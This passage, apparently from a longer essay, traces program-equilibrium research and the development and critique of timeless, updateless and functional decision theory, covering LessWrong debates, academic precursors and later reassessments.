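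With three players, the simple simulator's simulations multiply faster than they end. A run that does not stop at once has to simulate two opponents, so with ε = 0.05 each run starts 1.9 more on average. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this in their 2025 paper on simulation-based equilibria. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, each program passes the same list of random numbers to all its simulations, removing the first number at each level. A simulation stops when the next number is below ε, so they all stop at the same depth.

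If all the players can also see one public list of random numbers, these programs can support every outcome that the folk theorem allows. They cannot do so if the players have only private lists. Suppose two players must act together to punish Alice, who defects only occasionally. Each simulates her with different random numbers, so one may see her defect while the other does not, and the joint punishment then fails.

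Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based work but wonders which programs anyone can prove things about in practice. Both interpret the proofs as representing well-founded beliefs that agents hold about each other, and Filan hopes that something like Löb's theorem applies to those beliefs too. Both lines of research are still open. For example, Oesterheld expects that proof-searching programs with shared randomness can also achieve the full folk theorem, but he knew of no paper that proves it.

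Actual contests have mostly rewarded cruder methods. Oesterheld recalled that many entries in Alex Mennen's 2013 tournament on LessWrong simply checked the opponent's code for particular words. Filan entered a later contest on the prediction market Manifold. Each person could submit up to three short JavaScript programs, and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long. Many programs cooperated if they found a string in the opponent's code that seemed to signal cooperation. Filan realised afterwards that he would have done better to submit two programs that cooperated only with his third, and bet on the third to win. Oesterheld guessed that about 30% of the programs in such tournaments do nothing useful, so an entrant who wants to win should look for ways to exploit them.

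## Whether timeless and updateless decision theory were new

Causal decision theory can handle program games, because submitting a program has ordinary causal effects: the other player's program reads the text and responds to it. Tennenholtz therefore did not need a new theory of rational choice, and neither did the people who replaced copy-checking with proofs.

TDT and UDT are for an agent that can no longer choose its program. Its code already exists, someone has read, copied or predicted it, and the agent has to decide what to do now. Game theorists could have published program equilibrium first without addressing this question.

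A comment under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) illustrates how different the two questions are. The commenter imagined a player who designs one AI to join two others that run TDT. The AIs are paired at random for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 6, mutual cooperators get 5 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. The TDT programs know what the player submitted but not which opponent they are facing. If the player submits a CDT program, each TDT program expects 2.5 from cooperating, because half the time its opponent is the other TDT program, and 1 from defecting. It therefore cooperates, while the CDT program defects and gets 6. If the player had submitted a TDT program instead, it would have got 5.

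Even a player who believes in TDT should therefore submit a CDT program. The commenter argued that CDT and TDT agree about the consequences of submitting code that the other AIs can see. Yudkowsky replied that the TDT programs might defect whenever someone submitted a CDT program, to discourage such submissions. But he considered who gets to act first in such a standoff to be one of TDT's open problems.

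### From outputs to policies

Yudkowsky's argument for TDT starts with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who knows exactly how each was built and set, but has not done the multiplication, is unsure what either will display. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, seeing one display should not change what that person expects on the other, because the known starting states already account for any common cause. But anyone who sees 56,088 on Mars will expect 56,088 on Venus. Yudkowsky concluded that the diagram needs an extra node for the result of the calculation, with both displays depending on it.

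A TDT agent treats its own decision as a node of this kind. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in a second box only if it predicted that the agent would take the second box alone. A CDT agent takes both boxes, because its act cannot change what they contain, and usually leaves with $1,000. A TDT agent reasons that the prediction and the act both depend on the result of the same computation, so it takes only the second box and usually leaves with $1 million. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not yet say how to draw the diagram when one computation reasons about another without running it, as the proof-searching programs that forum members later built do.

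A different problem, counterfactual mugging, led the forum to move beyond TDT. A predictor tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

A CDT agent refuses because paying brings it nothing. A TDT agent also refuses. It accepts that the prediction depends on its own computation, but it has already learned that the coin landed tails, so it gives the $10,000 no weight. The introduction to the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the funder Open Philanthropy, gives failures like this as the reason later theories replaced TDT.

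A UDT agent pays. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, and the agent sticks to the better policy after it sees the coin. Even if the predictor is fallible, paying is the better policy as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse.

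Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the original UDT post, describes the agent as a program, S, that the universe runs as a subroutine. The agent considers what would happen throughout the universe if S returned one output instead of another. Dai wrote out counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, in which one branch calls S and the other calls a routine that predicts S. The agent adds up the results of both branches, even after an observation has ruled one out.

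Dai presented the theory as a combination of ideas from the forum and some of his own, and left large parts of it unspecified. He assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging the likely consequences of its outputs, and called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem. He also had no method for translating someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

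### The charge that UDT is trivial

cousin_it's reply in the thread under his 2012 post implies that someone had called UDT trivial. He answered that cooperating with an identical agent is a simple special case of UDT, and that people were writing mathematical papers about it. This helps him less than it seems to. Tennenholtz proved that two programs are in equilibrium, and the proof holds whether or not anyone accepts UDT's account of how a copy should reason. A general theory can also add very little to a special case that deserved a paper.

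He then asked why a trivial theory would have unsolved problems, and named three:

- Spurious proofs. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. Suppose it first finds a proof of "if I take the $10 I get nothing, and if I take the $5 I get $5". It takes the $5. The statement is then true, because a conditional whose "if" part is false counts as true. Löb's theorem can even guarantee that such a proof exists, since finding the proof is enough to make the statement true.
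- Agent simulates predictor. Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's program, learns what the second box contains, and so takes both boxes. The predictor can work out that much and leaves the second box empty. The extra computing power has cost the agent nearly $1 million.
- Logical uncertainty. An agent that has not finished a calculation needs probabilities for the possible results, but ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

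A critic objected that a confused group's "open problems" could be variations on the halting problem or the incompleteness theorems. For example, a group that kept trying to write a program that decides which programs halt would have an open problem forever. cousin_it challenged the critic to show that any of his three problems was equivalent to one of those results, and nobody did.

The critic had a partial argument about spurious proofs, which arise from Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's. But the theorem rules out only one way of defining an act's consequences, and a better one may exist. The critic was wrong about logical uncertainty. MIRI researchers later developed a mathematical theory of it, called logical induction, although it guarantees almost nothing about beliefs an agent forms after only a little computation.

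Another commenter made the more modest point that open problems are not necessarily hard. They may be open because they are recent or because few people care about them. UDT was three years old in 2012 and only a small group was working on it, so either explanation could apply. cousin_it's list is evidence that the theory was unfinished and that its gaps had mathematical content, but only weak evidence that the finished part was deep.

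His last argument was that problems look easy once solved. He remembered how much effort it took to move counterfactual mugging from the "impossible" pile to the "trivial" one, and said he was flattered when forum members found UDT's solutions obvious. His memory is good evidence of the effort, but people also work hard to reach results that others already have, as he had just discovered with quining cooperation.

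### Whether academia had gone wrong

The argument resumed on LessWrong in 2017, in the comments on a post about emergence, with Dai and cousin_it on opposite sides. cousin_it said that betting against academia was probably one of Yudkowsky's biggest mistakes. He thought the project would have had more work, more discussion and more credibility if it had been academic from the start.

Dai answered that academia can be terribly inefficient. Academics had published hundreds of papers on electronic cash, and none came close to the design of Bitcoin. They had also written dozens of papers on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about memory and choice, without getting very far. cousin_it replied that academics had invented the absent-minded driver, along with most of the prerequisites for both Bitcoin and UDT. In his account, academia had done the preliminary work for a new decision theory and got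 stuck, LessWrong took a key step, and the work stagnated because that step never made it back into academia.

Dai thought this was too generous. He argued that academic decision theory had gone in the wrong direction, so anyone who built on its latest work did worse than someone who started from an earlier point. He cited his own experience. Before he read Yudkowsky's posts, he had assumed that CDT improved on its rivals, and had tried to design a theory in which the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy. The result was much more complicated than the UDT he later posted.

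This is useful first-hand testimony that the academic consensus misled someone capable of better. But CDT's main academic rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), already gave the answers Dai came to prefer, so the testimony does not show that the whole field was wrong. An EDT agent picks the act it would most like to learn it had chosen, so it takes one box and cooperates with a sufficiently similar opponent. The LessWrong wiki's entry, *Updateless decision theory*, says that UDT treats consequences in the same way as EDT. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker still, because it sets one famous success by outsiders against the average output of a profession.

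Dai soon called his reply too hasty and combative. He agreed that academia might be unable to take particular steps in a field and still be of use to the field as a whole. He still doubted that it would recognise those steps when outsiders took them, and said that Yudkowsky had worked with someone to put TDT into academic form. cousin_it asked whether anyone had submitted the result for peer review, and Dai did not know. If nobody had, academics had at most ignored TDT rather than rejected it.

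### What philosophers and economists already had

The absent-minded driver problem, which the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, already separates a good policy from a good act. A driver passes two identical exits and cannot remember whether he has passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*². The best plan is *p* = ⅔, which has an expected payoff of 1⅓.

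The driver may reconsider when he reaches an exit. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he puts the chance that he is at the first at 60%. If he holds that figure fixed and recalculates, the best *p* appears to be ⅓. But continuing with probability ⅓ throughout gives an average payoff of only 1, so he does better by keeping to the plan, as a UDT agent does. Dai discussed the puzzle in September 2009 and cited a 1997 paper with a similar idea, although he noted that its authors did not like it.

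Philosophers had defended the same habit as a principle of rationality. In Edward McClennen's 1990 account of "resolute choice", an agent carries out the plan it judged best at the outset, even when a later act goes against its preferences at the time. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" assess the disposition behind an act. The closest match is Christopher Meacham's 2010 "cohesive decision theory", in which agents do what they would have bound themselves to do. Philosophers still work on the subject. Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute, including some that assess the agent's way of deliberating and then have it act accordingly.

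The other half of UDT, the idea that an agent's choice settles what its copies do, also has precursors. John Leslie argued in *Mind* in 1991 that someone with a perfect clone can ensure that two birds die by throwing one stone, and he applied this "quasi-causation" to Newcomb's problem. Wolfgang Spohn reached one-boxing, and then cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by having agents include their own decision situation in their causal picture of the world.

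Dai later asked why nobody in academia had taken up or rediscovered his ideas, and how large academia's blind spots were. Respondents pointed out that resolute choice appears in the introductory articles of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and one asked about LessWrong's own blind spots. Dai replied that these works contain parts of UDT, but that as far as he knew, none had combined choosing a policy in advance with treating the agent as a computation that may run in many places. He conceded that cohesive decision theory looks equivalent to UDT without the second idea.

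That defence is plausible, and none of the works above refutes it, but it narrows the claim of novelty. Dai's contribution in 2009 was a combination of ideas, stated in terms that suit a programmer designing an AI, and philosophers could reasonably ask why this combination deserved more attention than others.

### A referee's report

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explained why academics had been slow to take up the work. He had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of MIRI, on functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT and UDT. An FDT agent considers what would happen if FDT itself recommended each option. Schwarz says he recommended major revisions and resubmission, and that the editors rejected the paper, which had already been through one round of review. He thought it made a significant point but was unclear, poorly related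 to the existing literature and weakly argued. It did not mention Fisher's or Gauthier's theories, which closely resemble FDT.

This was the same kind of omission that had embarrassed cousin_it six years earlier, and it was easy to repair. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another FDT paper Soares co-wrote, cites Meacham and Spohn and appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Schwarz also has a more fundamental disagreement with the theory. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin someone unless they pay $1, and nothing like this will ever happen to them again. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers tend not to target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane because the blackmail has already happened and the agent can no longer avoid it. He admits neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

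Schwarz is more persuasive on the claim that FDT agents do better. Someone already facing the blackmailer does better by paying, though someone known never to pay may do better over a lifetime because fewer people will try to blackmail them. An engineer who wants to build a successful agent should care about the lifetime total, but he denies that this settles which act is rational. The engineer could also build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying, or enough concern for its twin to cooperate. And FDT would be a bad choice in a world where someone punishes FDT agents.

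A commenter replied that no decision theory can protect an agent from people who punish it for holding that theory. The commenter also argued that most cases where FDT does worse are impossible if predictions are perfect, because the predictor would have foreseen the refusal and never sent the threat. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind. He agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but did not accept that average as the test of a decision theory.

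Schwarz's technical objection is the hardest to avoid. If FDT recommends one box, then "FDT recommends two boxes" is a mathematical falsehood, and anything follows from it. An agent could derive that the second box would be empty, or contain $1 million, or contain a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that how to reason from such a supposition was an open question. The problem is closely related to the spurious proofs on cousin_it's list, in which an agent also draws useless conclusions from a false assumption about its own output. Schwarz suggested that the agent instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which need not be a mathematical falsehood. That would bring FDT closer to the dispositional theories that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to cite.

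### Second thoughts on the forum

cousin_it later narrowed his own claims for UDT. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he argued that UDT fits games in which all the players want the same outcome. If everyone in such a game uses it, they are in a Nash equilibrium and get the highest expected payoff available.

He gave the example of Alice and Bob, who sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. If both obey, each wins $500; if only one obeys, each wins $100; if neither does, they get nothing. An agent using Dai's original version of UDT looks for a proof of what happens if everyone told to press button 1 complies. It may find none, because the payoff also depends on someone who received a different instruction. Dai fixed this in 2010 by having the agent choose the whole mapping from instructions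 to buttons.

The new formulation leaves out the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players want different outcomes. cousin_it found it a bit worrying to lose even the symmetric case, but came to see the omission as a sanity check. Cooperation in the dilemma requires detailed proofs about the other player to prevent cheating, and he had been telling people for years that this made UDT unusable in real life. He no longer expected decision theory to absorb game theory. He said he had warned LaVictoire, months before the paper on proof-based cooperation came out, that the approach would lead to "a zoo of solutions" with no single best one. In 2012 he had defended UDT by pointing to cooperation between identical agents, a problem he now assigned to bargaining theory.

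Dai went further in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. He suggested that MIRI had been wrong to present FDT as a clear advance, and might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new puzzles. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. His seven major open problems include the game in which a lone CDT program profits from a population of TDT programs, and the question of how humans, who cannot read their own source code, should judge whether their decisions are linked to anyone else's. They also include the problem of reasoning from false statements about one's own output, a version of which cousin_it had listed more than a decade earlier.

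In 2012 cousin_it defended the theory by citing its open problems as a sign of depth, while Dai treats them as the main contribution. Some of these problems would trouble anyone who thinks about copies and predictors. Others, such as what would follow if one's own algorithm returned a different output, arise only for someone who already describes a choice as the output of an algorithm, and the 2012 critic's suspicion still has some force against those.

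In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied recently proposed giving up the claim to a rival decision theory. Schmied starts from common ground: people often gain by binding themselves in advance. Even a CDT agent would sign a contract to pay in counterfactual mugging if someone offered it before the coin toss. Schmied proposes making a single "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Someone who makes it acts like an FDT agent without having to claim that each act is rational when the time comes.

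Schmied tests this on a version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. A person must take one of two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the right one will cover the room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected the person to go right. An FDT agent goes left and burns to death. In advance, going left seemed to carry only a tiny risk of death and would almost certainly avoid the cleaning. Schmied thinks the choice is easier to understand as loyalty to an earlier self.

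If that is all the forum's theories amount to, McClennen and Meacham had already proposed most of it. Schmied argues that the forum's theories add something more, and illustrates it by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with a fact that could never have been otherwise, such as whether a distant digit of π is odd. Once the agent knows the digit, it knows the other outcome was never possible, so a theory that assesses dispositions using present knowledge gives that outcome no weight. A UDT agent still gives it weight and pays. Schmied expects Fisher's and Gauthier's theories to fail here but had not read their papers in full, so the comparison still needs to be checked against them.

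In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Dai objected to giving up the word "rational". He wanted a theory under which people should always do what is rational, and did not want to concede the point before anyone had ruled out such a theory. Schmied replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Schmied does not hold the commitment view either, and expects it to fail in the end because nobody can justify these choices without taking a position on metaphysics, including whether the possibilities an agent has ruled out are in any sense real.
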